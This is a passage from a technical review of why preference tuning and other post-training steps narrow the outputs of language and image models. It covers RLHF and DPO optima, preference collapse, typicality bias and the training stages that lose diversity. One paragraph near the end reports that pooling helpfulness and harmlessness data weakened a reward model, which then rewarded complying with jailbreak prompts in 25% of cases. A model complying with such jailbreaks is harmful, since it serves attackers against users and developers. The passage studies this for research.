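Yet GPT-4o could write down the right distribution. Jang and colleagues measured the share of probability that would have to move to turn the model's distribution into the requested one. Across five tasks, this distance was at least 0.43 for all eight prompts that asked for one answer per call, including prompts that pointed out the bias or guided the model through a sampling method. It fell to 0.03 when the model gave the probabilities, or a list of example answers, in a single reply. One likely reason is that a model writing a list can use the earlier items to balance the later ones. Separate calls can't compensate for each other, so they give the right proportions only if the probabilities are right in every call.

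The same gap appeared with real opinion data. Jang and colleagues took 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and had GPT-4o answer each one as 100 different people. They also asked it once per question, without profiles, for the distribution of Americans' answers.

| Method | Distance from the real answers |
|---|---|
| Answering as 100 invented people | 0.46 |
| Answering as 100 real respondents | 0.48 |
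| Describing the whole distribution in one reply | 0.22 |

The researchers also put some questions to the same simulated person 50 times. In 57% of these cases, GPT-4o gave the same answer all 50 times. Lack of knowledge doesn't seem to be the main reason for the poor results, because even on the 25 questions that the model described worst, its descriptions were more accurate than its answers as individuals.

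GPT-4o kept a fair amount of information about how opinions vary and could report it, but its answers across repeated calls did not reflect that variation. This is evidence against the view that a finite model must discard human variety. Skobelev and colleagues provide further evidence: fine-tuning on real survey answers brought the diversity of models' answers to the human level without making the models larger.

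A model's description of a distribution can be stable but wrong, so researchers need to check it against real answers. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine open models for the probabilities that travellers would choose each of 300 American airports. Each model's top choices quickly stabilised when the question was repeated, but the distributions differed greatly between models. Llama models of different sizes agreed on the five most likely destinations in fewer than 13% of cases.

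### Does one answer average many people?

An earlier conjecture would link the narrow answers directly to averaging. In *Large Language Models for Psycholinguistic Plausibility Pretesting* (2024), Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant had models rate the plausibility of sentences from 1 to 7, collecting 20 ratings per sentence. GPT-4's average ratings correlated well with people's, but its individual ratings of a sentence varied far less than people's did, even at a temperature of 1.5.

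Amouyal and colleagues suggest that each of a model's ratings may act like an average over many people, because the model learns from texts by many authors. If people's ratings of a sentence have variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $N$ independent ratings has the same mean but a variance of $\sigma^2/N$. Dividing the human variance by the model's then gives an estimate of $N$. For example, if people's ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 and the model's had one of 0.5, each model rating would act like the average of nine people's ratings.

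The idea fits the low variance well, but learning from many authors doesn't by itself cause averaging. If half the authors would rate a sentence 1 and half would rate it 7, the average of many ratings is close to 4, but likelihood training rewards a model for giving 1 and 7 half the probability each.

Amouyal and colleagues' own results also fit the conjecture poorly. In one set of 50 sentences, each with 40 human ratings, the average ratings from one half of the people correlated at 0.91 with those from the other half. If each model rating were itself an average over several people, the average of 20 model ratings should predict the human averages at least that well. The best model, GPT-3.5, reached a correlation of 0.79. For the difference in plausibility between paired sentences, its correlation with people was lower, at 0.31. Averaging over many people reduces noise, so small differences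 should be easier to detect in such an average.

### The mean or the most common answer?

For many survey questions, the average answer is close to the most common one. If most people with a given profile rate their lives 7 out of 10 and the rest are spread evenly around that, a model that always answers 7 could be giving either the average or the most common answer. Questions that split people into two groups make it easier to tell which, because the average falls between the groups and the most common answer falls within one of them.

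In an invented example, 55% of one group and 45% of an equally large group support a policy. Support counts as 1 and opposition as 0, and a system knows only which group a person belongs to.

| System | Output for the two groups | SD ratio | Slope | Correlation between runs | Gap between groups ÷ real gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional mean | 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Random draw | 1 in 55% and 45% of cases | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
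| Most common answer | always 1 and always 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |

The system that gives the most common answer has the full human spread even though it is deterministic. Its slope is low, and it greatly exaggerates the difference between the groups. If support were 55% and 65% instead, it would output 1 for everyone and have no spread. Choosing the most common answer can therefore compress or exaggerate differences between people, depending on the question. In contrast, the predictions of an ideal conditional-mean predictor can never vary more than the real outcomes.

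GPT, Gemini and Grok have a similar combination of low slopes, stable answers and exaggerated group differences on the General and Effects indexes. This pattern fits models that give the most common answer better than models that give the mean. But a model that overestimated the influence of education or money would produce the same pattern, and averaging five answers makes the explanations harder still to distinguish.

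Jang and colleagues tested this more directly by telling GPT-4o to choose between options 1 and 5 with equal probability and never to choose 2, 3 or 4. The mean of that distribution is 3, but the model chose option 1 in all 200 calls. This is an easier test than a survey question on which people are divided, because the instruction ruled out the middle options. Even so, the model lost variety by settling on one of two equally likely answers, as in the coffee joke, and not by averaging them.

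GPT-4o's usual answer to a survey question also depended on how the researchers presented the question. When they shuffled the options, reworded the question and moved the profile within the prompt, the model's answers for the same simulated person varied more. The conditional mean for that person would be the same in every version. Jang and colleagues also tested base models from three families, and these came closer to the requested distributions than their instruction-tuned versions did, although they were not reliable either. Much of the narrowing in these models therefore arose after pre-training, whereas the squared-loss explanation implies that it should be present from the start.

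## How does preference tuning narrow outputs?

Likelihood training penalizes a model for getting the proportions of people's answers wrong. Preference tuning has no such check, because it only moves probability towards the answers with the highest scores. If two jokes score 5.0 and 4.9, telling the second one almost half the time doesn't increase the model's reward. Only the KL penalty preserves the earlier proportions, and its effect is weak at the strengths developers normally use.

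### The distribution that training aims for

For a single request, let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ be the reference model's probability of answer $y$, $\pi(y)$ the tuned model's probability and $r(y)$ the reward. Standard RLHF looks for the $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

To solve this, define a new distribution that multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the reward, with $Z$ as the constant that makes the total 1:

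$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Solving this equation for the reward gives $r(y)=\beta\log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))+\beta\log Z$. Putting that into the objective leaves

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is zero only when its two distributions are equal. So $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves the same result with derivatives and adds that every answer the reference model could give keeps some probability if $\beta$ is above zero.

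DPO has the same target. It uses the rearranged formula to write the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities, so it needs no separate reward model (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*).

The constant $Z$ cancels when one compares two answers, $a$ and $b$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\;e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}.$$

The ratio therefore depends on how common the two answers were before tuning and on the gap between their rewards, which the formula divides by $\beta$ and then exponentiates.

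### From 60% of raters to 98% of answers

Reward models usually follow the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a gap in reward into the odds that a rater prefers one answer. If a share $p$ of raters prefer $a$ to $b$, the fitted gap satisfies $e^{r(a)-r(b)}=p/(1-p)$. With equal reference probabilities, the tuned model then gives the two answers in the ratio

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

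*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives this result and reports that $\beta$ is typically between 0.01 and 0.1. Preference tuning therefore typically raises the raters' odds to a power, $1/\beta$, between 10 and 100. If 60% of raters prefer one answer and $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds go from 1.5 to $1.5^{10}\approx 58$, and the majority's answer gets about 98% of the probability.

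| Raters who prefer the first answer | Its probability at β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% | 100% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | almost 100% | 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | almost 100% | 100% |

Slocum and colleagues give the example of a hard geometry problem. Of the solutions that raters preferred, 60% use classical geometry and 40% use coordinates, but only coordinates will solve this problem. A model that kept those proportions would try coordinates at least once in ten attempts 99% of the time. A model that matched the target for $\beta=0.1$ would do so only 16% of the time.

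Sharpening is useful when the minority is mistaken. If 80% of raters recognise the correct answer to a factual question, a model that gives that answer 99.9999% of the time is better than one that copies the raters' errors. Slocum and colleagues cite a 37% disagreement rate between raters in the dataset they used, and researchers attribute much of this disagreement to random noise. The formula treats noise and real differences of opinion the same way, because the reward model learns only what share of raters preferred each answer.

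Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for the loss of diversity. This seems odd at first, because a stronger penalty brings the target closer to the reference model, and removing the penalty makes the narrowing complete. Their argument is that the penalty does two jobs:

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta H(\pi)+\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y).$$

The penalty's entropy term, $H(\pi)$, rewards variety, while its other term rewards text to which the reference model assigns high probability. A single setting controls both terms, so developers cannot reward variety more without also tying the model more closely to its untuned behaviour. The penalty therefore does not cause the narrowing, but its design makes the narrowing hard to avoid.

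Real training also does not always use a fixed $\beta$. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* describes how the first work to apply RLHF to language models set a target for the KL divergence and raised or lowered $\beta$ during training to reach it. A target like this limits how far the model moves overall, but the model can lose variety while adding very little to the divergence. Going from an even split between two answers to always giving one of them adds only $\log 2$, about 0.69.

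### Preference collapse

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts with the case of no penalty. If 51% of raters prefer one answer, a reward model that captures this exactly gives that answer a slightly higher reward. A model that maximises expected reward will then give that answer every time, so the other 49% of raters have no influence on the output, even though the reward model has made no error.

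Raheja and Pochhi call this case preference collapse. Xiao and colleagues, who introduced the term, use it for an effect that can occur even with the penalty. Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer B to answer A, but the reference model gives A 99 times as often as B. At $\beta=1$, the optimum weights A by $0.99\times0.3$ and B by $0.01\times0.7$. A still gets 98% of the probability, because the reference model's 99:1 ratio in favor of A outweighs the raters' 7:3 preference for B.

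To see how often this could matter, Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. In most pairs, the reference model gave nearly all the probability to one answer, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suggest that differences in length may be responsible, because each extra token multiplies a text's probability by a number below 1. If so, the lopsided pairs are weak evidence about diversity of ideas. A particular long answer is much less likely than a particular short one, but there are far more long answers, so together they may be common.

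### Why a rare good answer stays rare

If several answers are equally good, one might hope that training would make them equally common. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that the standard objective does not aim for this. When two answers have the same reward, the exponential in the ratio formula equals 1, which leaves

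$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}.$$

If two answers receive the same reward and one was 15 times rarer than the other before training, it should still be 15 times rarer afterwards, whatever the value of $\beta$. This applies directly to mathematics and code, where a program typically gives every correct answer a reward of 1 and every wrong answer 0. Correct answers become more likely as a group, but an unusual proof remains as rare relative to the standard one as it was before.

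When rewards differ even slightly, a weak penalty has a much larger effect. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that at $\beta=0.001$, which they describe as a common setting, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better answer more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as an equally familiar alternative. (The same $\beta$ is a weaker penalty when rewards are on a larger scale, so its value means little without knowing the scale.)

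They also work through a case in which the better answers are rarer. The better answers have a reward of 1.0 and the common ones 0.75, but the reference model gives each common answer about 6.7 times the probability of a better one. The two kinds become equally likely at $\beta\approx0.13$. At 0.15 the common answers are slightly more likely, at 0.10 the better ones are 1.8 times as likely as the common ones, and at 0.01 they are about ten billion times as likely. Both kinds appear regularly only in a narrow range of $\beta$, which differs from one request to the next.

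GX-Chen and colleagues argue that preference tuning narrows outputs because the target distribution usually has one peak. Another common explanation is the direction of the KL penalty. If you fit a single bell curve to data with two peaks, minimising the "reverse" divergence, which RLHF uses, makes the curve settle on one peak, whereas minimising the "forward" divergence makes it cover both. But this happens because a bell curve has only one peak. A language model can represent two, so it can match a two-peaked target with either divergence. Switching to a forward penalty changes the formula for the target, but answers with equal rewards still keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference model.

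Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, give the type of penalty more importance. In their experiments on mathematics and database queries, a penalty that kept comparing the model with its initial version improved both the success rate of single attempts and the chance that at least one of several attempts would succeed. This may be compatible with GX-Chen and colleagues' argument, which is mainly about where training ends, because a penalty can also affect how the model gets there.

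Narrowing also depends on when training stops, because a short run may not reach a target that has a single peak. GX-Chen and colleagues tuned a small chat model, Qwen3-1.7B, on open-ended requests and counted how many distinct kinds of answer it gave. The count was 4.01 before a short tuning run and 3.96 or 3.88 afterwards, depending on the algorithm, which is within the margin of error. A measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.22 to 0.19, while variety in wording increased.

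### Common answers get more practice

In another experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B to choose randomly between 1 and 2, and gave it a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. According to their formula, the model should have kept giving the two numbers in their original ratio. Instead, across a range of penalty strengths, the model ended up giving only one number in all but one of the ordinary training runs. In most runs that number was 1, which the model had favoured from the start.

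Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation for this extra narrowing. They blame the goal of maximising expected reward, because expected reward multiplies each answer's reward by the answer's current probability. In practice, a model tries its common answers more often, so training reinforces them more often. Let $a_i$ be the advantage of answer $i$, which is its reward minus the model's current average reward. In an idealised version of training, the probabilities change according to

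$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j.$$

Suppose a model gives one correct answer 40% of the time, another correct answer 10% of the time and a wrong answer the remaining 50%. The average reward is 0.5, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.5. The right-hand side is $0.20-0.05$, which is positive, so the ratio of the common correct answer's probability to the rarer one's grows, even though both are equally good. In a numerical solution of the equation, this ratio rises from 4 to about 14 by the time the wrong answer's probability has fallen to 5%, and to about 30 by the time it reaches 1%.

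In one test, Sinha and colleagues trained a program to move around a grid with four equally good regions. Ordinary training put most of the probability on one region, even with a bonus for randomness.

This collapse depends on the rewards and the KL penalty, so they go too far in calling it inevitable. If every answer has the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the equation predicts no change, so the feedback starts only when some answers have lower rewards than others. A KL penalty also pulls the ratio back, and the penalised optimum in the example is still 4 to 1. The feedback therefore matters most when the penalty is weak, or when training stops long before it reaches the optimum.

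### Raters prefer familiar text

So far the rewards have reflected quality correctly. Zhang and colleagues' typicality bias adds an error in the rewards themselves. They model a rater's reward as

$$r(y)=r_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y),$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality and $\alpha$ is the strength of the preference for familiar text. The base model's log probability serves as the measure of familiarity. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

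$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}.$$

Among equally good answers, the last factor is constant and tuning raises the reference probabilities to the power $1+\alpha/\beta$. If $\alpha$ is 0.4 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the exponent is 5. Reference probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% then become 97%, 3% and 0.01% after normalization. For one-word answers, this is the same as sampling at a temperature of 0.2, except that the change is part of the model's weights, so a user who leaves the temperature at 1 still gets it.

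Typicality bias could explain why the coffee joke is so familiar, because it favours the joke that the base model already produces most often, whereas small errors in a reward model might favour any joke. If companies train on similar text and their raters share the bias, their models should end up with the same joke.

The main evidence comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and found that raters tended to judge the more typical answer more helpful. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with one base model as the measure of typicality and 0.65 with another. The odds that raters favored the more typical answer rose 42% to 47% with each standard deviation increase in the typicality gap.

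Zhang and colleagues also used five base models to check four other preference datasets. Raters preferred the more typical answer in 52% to 62% of pairs, where 50% would mean no bias. GPT-4 made the judgements in one dataset, so the pattern may not be limited to human raters.

However, the estimates of $\alpha$ can't be used directly in the exponent, because Zhang and colleagues fitted them to the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. For example, if two 100-token answers differ by 0.1 in average log probability per token, the fitted weight of 0.57 adds 0.057 to the reward of the more typical one. At $\beta=0.1$, this multiplies its odds by about 1.8, whereas using 0.57 directly in the formula would multiply them by $e^{57}$. The data support the direction of the effect, but they don't show that the exponent is close to 5 for long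 answers.

Correctness is also only one part of quality. Typical text may be easier to follow, and a rater who prefers it for that reason is not biased. In the experiment with 1 and 2, a program gave both numbers the same reward and the model still collapsed, so collapse can happen without typicality bias.

Collecting more comparisons would not remove the bias, as Skobelev and colleagues point out, because even a perfectly estimated reward contains it.

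### Where averaging does enter

Preference tuning does involve averages, but they are averages of judgements about answers. One arises when a single reward model learns from raters who disagree. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what happens when the reward model does not know who made each comparison. They prove that, if raters compare all pairs equally often, the fitted rewards put answers in the same order as a voting rule called the Borda count:

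$$\mathrm{BC}(a)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_b P(a\text{ preferred to }b),$$

where $n$ is the number of possible answers. An answer's score is its average chance of beating the others.

Fitting ratings with squared error would instead give each answer its average value to people, and the two methods can rank answers differently. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on university admissions, whose users mostly come from richer families. The chatbot can mention the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, or use the space for something else. Suppose that 80% of users are well off and value the other content at 1 and the grant information at 0, while the remaining 20% value the grant information at 10 and the other content at 0. The grant information has the higher average value, 2.0 compared with 0.8. But users would choose the other content in 80% of comparisons,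 and at $\beta=0.1$ the tuned model would leave out the grant information 99.9999% of the time.

Comparisons record which answer a rater prefers but not by how much, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average value raters give each answer from them. But they also prove that if disagreement works like random noise that affects every answer equally, preference tuning ranks the answers in the same order as average value does.

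*Distortion of AI Alignment*, a theoretical paper, measures how far the tuned model can fall short of the best achievable average value. It finds that, in the worst case, the shortfall for RLHF and DPO can grow exponentially with how decisively individual raters choose, or even without limit. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* replies that the exponential growth comes from a mismatch between the answers raters compare and those the reference model gives, and is not a basic property of RLHF.

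Pooling can also weaken a safeguard. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a dataset in which half the comparisons recorded which answer was more helpful and the other half which was more harmless. They tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. The reward model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful answer higher for 4% of the prompts, but its scores did not identify the helpful answers to ordinary questions. The model trained on both kinds of comparison scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of the prompts. Tuning a chatbot to maximise that model's scores would reward it for complying with those prompts.

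Some versions of RLHF use squared error. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used training algorithm, usually trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer, with squared error as the loss. Suppose a half-told joke has two equally likely endings, with rewards of 2 and 6. The critic predicts the conditional mean, 4. PPO then makes the ending that scored 6 more likely, because its reward is above the prediction, and the ending that scored 2 less likely. PPO uses the average to decide which ending to reinforce, and the model never produces an average ending.

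A preference-tuning method called identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses squared error more directly. In the form that Raheja and Pochhi give, IPO chooses a number $z$ for each pair of answers, equal to $\beta$ times the change in their log odds. If a share $p$ of raters prefer the first answer, the average loss is

$$p(z-1)^2+(1-p)(z+1)^2,$$

which is lowest at $z=2p-1$. This is the average vote, if a vote for the first answer counts as +1 and a vote for the second as −1. With a 60–40 split, equal reference probabilities and $\beta=0.1$, the odds become $e^{0.2/0.1}\approx7.4$, and the majority's answer gets 88% of the probability. Under DPO it would get 98%. If the raters are unanimous, DPO's target odds are infinite, while IPO's are about 22,000 to 1. At the same $\beta$, the squared loss therefore narrows the output less.

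### A blend or a single peak

The difference between averaging answers and averaging scores is clearest when people want different things. Suppose 60% of people like their curry mild, at 2 on a ten-point scale, and 40% like it hot, at 8. A third recipe is medium, at 5, and is nobody's favourite. Raters compare every pair of recipes equally often and choose the one closer to their own taste. The reference model produces all three recipes equally often.

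| System | Mild | Medium | Hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's favourites | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Squared-error predictor | – | always 4.4, close to medium | – |
| Likelihood training on favourites | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Preference tuning, β = 0.1 | 93% | 6% | under 1% |
| Preference tuning, no penalty | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The predictor and the tuned model both lose variety, but only the predictor produces a curry that is nobody's favourite. If a small change in the population shifted the majority preference from mild to hot, the predictor's output would rise only from 4.4 to 5.6, while the tuned model's would switch from almost always mild to almost always hot.

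Preference tuning can still choose a compromise if it is popular as a second choice. Suppose 45% of people prefer mild curry, 45% prefer hot and 10% prefer medium. Everyone in the first two groups ranks medium second, and the last group splits evenly between mild and hot as its second choice. Medium then beats each of the others in 55% of comparisons, and at $\beta=0.1$ the tuned model recommends it 79% of the time. The model chooses medium because it wins the comparisons, though this result alone could be mistaken for averaging. If raters hated medium curry, the tuned model would avoid it, whereas the squared-error predictor would still output something close to it.

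### Image generators

Diffusion models can reproduce the full variety of their data, but two later steps narrow what users of image generators see.

The first is guidance, a setting that makes pictures match the prompt more closely. At each step of removing noise, the program asks the network for two predictions, one with the prompt and one without. It then moves further in the direction from the second to the first than the network's own prediction would take it. By Bayes' rule, the difference between the two predictions points towards pictures that make the prompt $c$ more probable. With a guidance weight $w$, the results roughly follow

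$$p(x)\;p(c\,|\,x)^w,$$

where $w=1$ gives the ordinary distribution of pictures for that prompt. This has the same form as the optimum of preference tuning, with $\log p(c\,|\,x)$ as the reward and $w$ in place of $1/\beta$.

Suppose a collection has equal numbers of retriever and terrier pictures, and the caption "a dog" appears on 30% of the retriever pictures and 20% of the terrier pictures. Given that caption and no extra guidance, the model draws retrievers 60% of the time. With a guidance weight of 7.5, the formula gives 95%. Real programs follow the formula only approximately, because they apply the correction at every noise level and not just to the finished picture.

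Reward tuning can narrow the output further. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe image generators that score well on automated measures of human preference but produce the same style, similar faces or overexposed pictures for very different prompts. They call this preference mode collapse and argue that the main cause is bias in the reward model.

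Chen and colleagues give the example of HPS-v2.1, a reward model that compares an embedding of the picture with an embedding of the prompt and tends to favour smooth, glossy images. In one case, the prompt was for a minimalist picture, but the generator produced an oily, over-rendered one. A person gave it a low score, but the reward model gave it a high one. When they added the word "realistic" to the prompts of glossy pictures, the reward fell, which suggests that the original score rewarded the gloss.

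This differs from typicality bias in text. The base model already favoured the coffee joke, and raters may well like it. The glossy style comes from the reward model's errors, so tuning can reduce variety and also make pictures worse to the people whose preferences it is meant to serve. A KL penalty limits the drift, but Chen and colleagues note that developers have to find its strength by trial and error, and they prefer to correct the reward.

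DivGenBench measures this narrowing with 3,200 prompts that ask for specific identities, art styles, layouts, and lighting and colour. It tests whether a generator still produces different pictures when users ask for different things. A generator could pass this test and still draw nearly the same dog every time someone asks for "a dog", because the benchmark doesn't measure diversity within a prompt.

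## At which training stage is diversity lost, and how much of the loss is fewer errors?

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. Asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. The tuned model put roughly 10% to 70% of its probability on one number, usually 97, 33 or 42. Conjecture also tried higher temperatures on another question, "Are bugs real?", but 1.4 made little difference and 1.9 soon produced nonsense.

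The post's original title attributed the collapse to RLHF. Its author corrected this after learning from several sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. OpenAI had described the method only as similar to RLHF but slightly different. The observations still stand, but they do not show which kind of training caused the collapse. They also fit poorly with the idea that tuning simply sharpens the base model's existing preferences, as typicality bias would. In that case the tuned model should have favoured 42 throughout, but its ranking of the numbers seemed unrelated to davinci's.

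Kirk and colleagues (2024) found that RLHF reduced diversity compared with supervised fine-tuning, both among answers to the same prompt and among answers to different prompts.

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*, compared ten open models with people on tasks that have no right answer. In one task, people saw a word such as "chalk" or "obligation" and picked the colour they most associated with it from 88 options. Each person answered twice per word, so the researchers could separate differences between people from inconsistency within one person. No model matched the variation between people. Preference-tuned models mostly showed no more variety than their counterparts without preference tuning, although the Gemma models were an exception when the researchers varied the temperature. In a second task, on which animals or politicians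 resemble each other, only a few models reached the human level, none of them preference-tuned. Most models without preference tuning also fell short, so preference tuning can't be the only cause.

### Three routes from one base model

Comparing a base model with a finished one does not show which stage in between caused the loss. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured diversity after every stage. They used 13 published checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, which its developers trained further along three routes:

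- The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. They went through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning (RL) on answers that a program can check.
- The Instruct models answer directly. They went through the same three stages with different data.
- The six RL-Zero models skipped SFT and DPO, and each went straight from the base model to RL.

Karouzos and colleagues collected 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, removed any written reasoning, and measured the average distance between the embeddings of the final answers. The table shows how much diversity each stage removed or added, as a percentage of the base model's diversity. The last column shows the percentage that the six RL-Zero models kept on average.

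| Task | Think: SFT | DPO | RL | Instruct: SFT | DPO | RL | RL-Zero: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | −38 | −23 | −5 | 93 |
| News summaries (XSum) | −80 | −6 | +6 | −37 | −44 | 0 | 94 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | −64 | −6 | 0 | −39 | +21 | −37 | 95 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | −73 | −7 | +9 | −73 | −4 | 0 | 105 |
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | −56 | −6 | −1 | −49 | −9 | −4 | 100 |
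| Contested topics (PRISM) | −75 | −3 | +1 | −65 | −11 | −1 | 95 |

The finished Think model kept 38% of the base model's diversity, and the finished Instruct model kept 34%. The effective number of different answers out of 16, measured by the Vendi score, fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. Diversity of wording often increased. On the story task, the Think model's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so a check for repeated phrases would have missed the loss.

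The 93% figure for RL-Zero is less impressive than it looks, because many of these models had changed little. They solved 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. However, a version trained for longer on code raised first-attempt success on HumanEval from 1.6% to 66.5%, and its answers were slightly more varied overall than the base model's. On average, models trained on instruction-following rewards kept 99% of the base model's diversity, while those trained on code kept 88%.

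### Copying two teachers

The largest loss came from SFT, which is likelihood training. This is consistent with the result that likelihood training preserves variety, because that result is about the variety in the training data. Think's roughly 2.3 million SFT examples came from just two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.

Suppose people answer a request in ten equally common ways, so two people agree 10% of the time. Two teachers each supply half of a student's training data, and one always gives the first answer while the other always gives the second. The student with the lowest cross-entropy gives each of these two answers half the time, so two of its answers match 50% of the time. Its collision ratio is 1 when measured against its training data and 5 when measured against people. In this example, the student reproduces the distribution of its training data, so the loss of diversity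 comes from the data rather than the loss function.

The Instruct models provide some evidence for this explanation. Their SFT stage started from Think-SFT, which had on average only 38% of the base model's diversity. Training on 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources then raised that figure to 62%. SFT therefore reduced diversity with one dataset and increased it with another, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that prediction inherently narrows output.

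However, this comparison did not isolate the number of teachers, because the Instruct data also left out the written reasoning and added examples of calling software functions. Training on that data directly from the base model might also have produced a different level of diversity. Karouzos and colleagues infer from the data's origin that the teachers' answers were too alike, and leave direct tests of different data to future work. They studied one model size and sampled at a temperature of 0.6. That setting made the base model's answers about 11% less diverse than its recommended settings did, which is small beside a 62% loss, but the effect on the tuned models might differ.

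An experiment at temperature 1 suggests the same conclusion. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, drew ten answers per prompt from four training stages of an older model, OLMo-2-7B. They used a separate language model to measure how unpredictable the last answer was, given the earlier ones. If the last answer is easy to predict, the set has little diversity. They multiplied the unpredictability by a measure of coherence so that gibberish would not score well.

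| Stage | General requests | Requests chosen to have many good answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.481 | 0.481 |
| After SFT | 0.329 | 0.369 |
| After DPO | 0.286 | 0.312 |
| After RL | 0.281 | 0.303 |

SFT accounted for 76% of the total drop in the score on the first set of prompts and 63% on the second. The score also depends on how predictable each answer is by itself, so part of the drop may come from plainer writing instead of greater similarity between answers.

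Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, blames DPO instead. Liu asked models factual questions and counted how often ten answers to the same question all fell into one group, judged by overlap in wording. In one family of models, this happened on none of the questions for the base model, 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO, so more than a third of the rise came from SFT. The measure also registers only complete collapse, so a model that went from ten different answers to two would look unchanged. In other families, the rate was only 0.5% for Tulu 3 after DPO and RL, but for Qwen3-14B it rose from 1.0% in the base model to 28.5% in the finished one. The stage responsible may differ between models, depending on the data and on how much diversity the earlier stages left.

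### Lighthouses: rare in the data, common in the stories

Copying the training data doesn't explain every case. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, using five versions of the request "Write a story." More than half of the stories featured a lighthouse, and 26.5% had a character called Elias. At least one of 11 words, including "lighthouse", "keeper", "Elias", "Mara" and "clockmaker", appeared in 88.3% of the stories.

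The Allen Institute publishes Olmo 3's training data, so Hamilton and Mimno could search it for the source. These words are rare in published novels and in the pre-training text. Only 3.9% of the 78,958 stories in the later stages' data contained any of the 11 words. The share rose from 3.0% in the SFT data to 8.0% in the DPO data, counting only the preferred answers, and 10.9% in the RL data. A model that reproduced the overall proportions in any of these datasets would write far fewer lighthouse stories.

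This is strong evidence against simple copying. But a model learns which stories follow which requests, and much of the data is fan fiction and other stories with specific subjects. A fairer comparison would be with stories that answer a bare "Write a story", where lighthouses could be much more common. Another possibility, which Hamilton and Mimno suggest but have not tested, is that later training steers the model away from copyrighted characters and adult content, leaving it with the few harmless stories it has seen.

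The particular names may matter less than the model's tendency to settle on a few. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, studied 20 models and found that when a prompt banned the overused names, the models overused new ones. If a few training examples had merely made names like "Elias" too common, banning those names should have removed most of the repetition.

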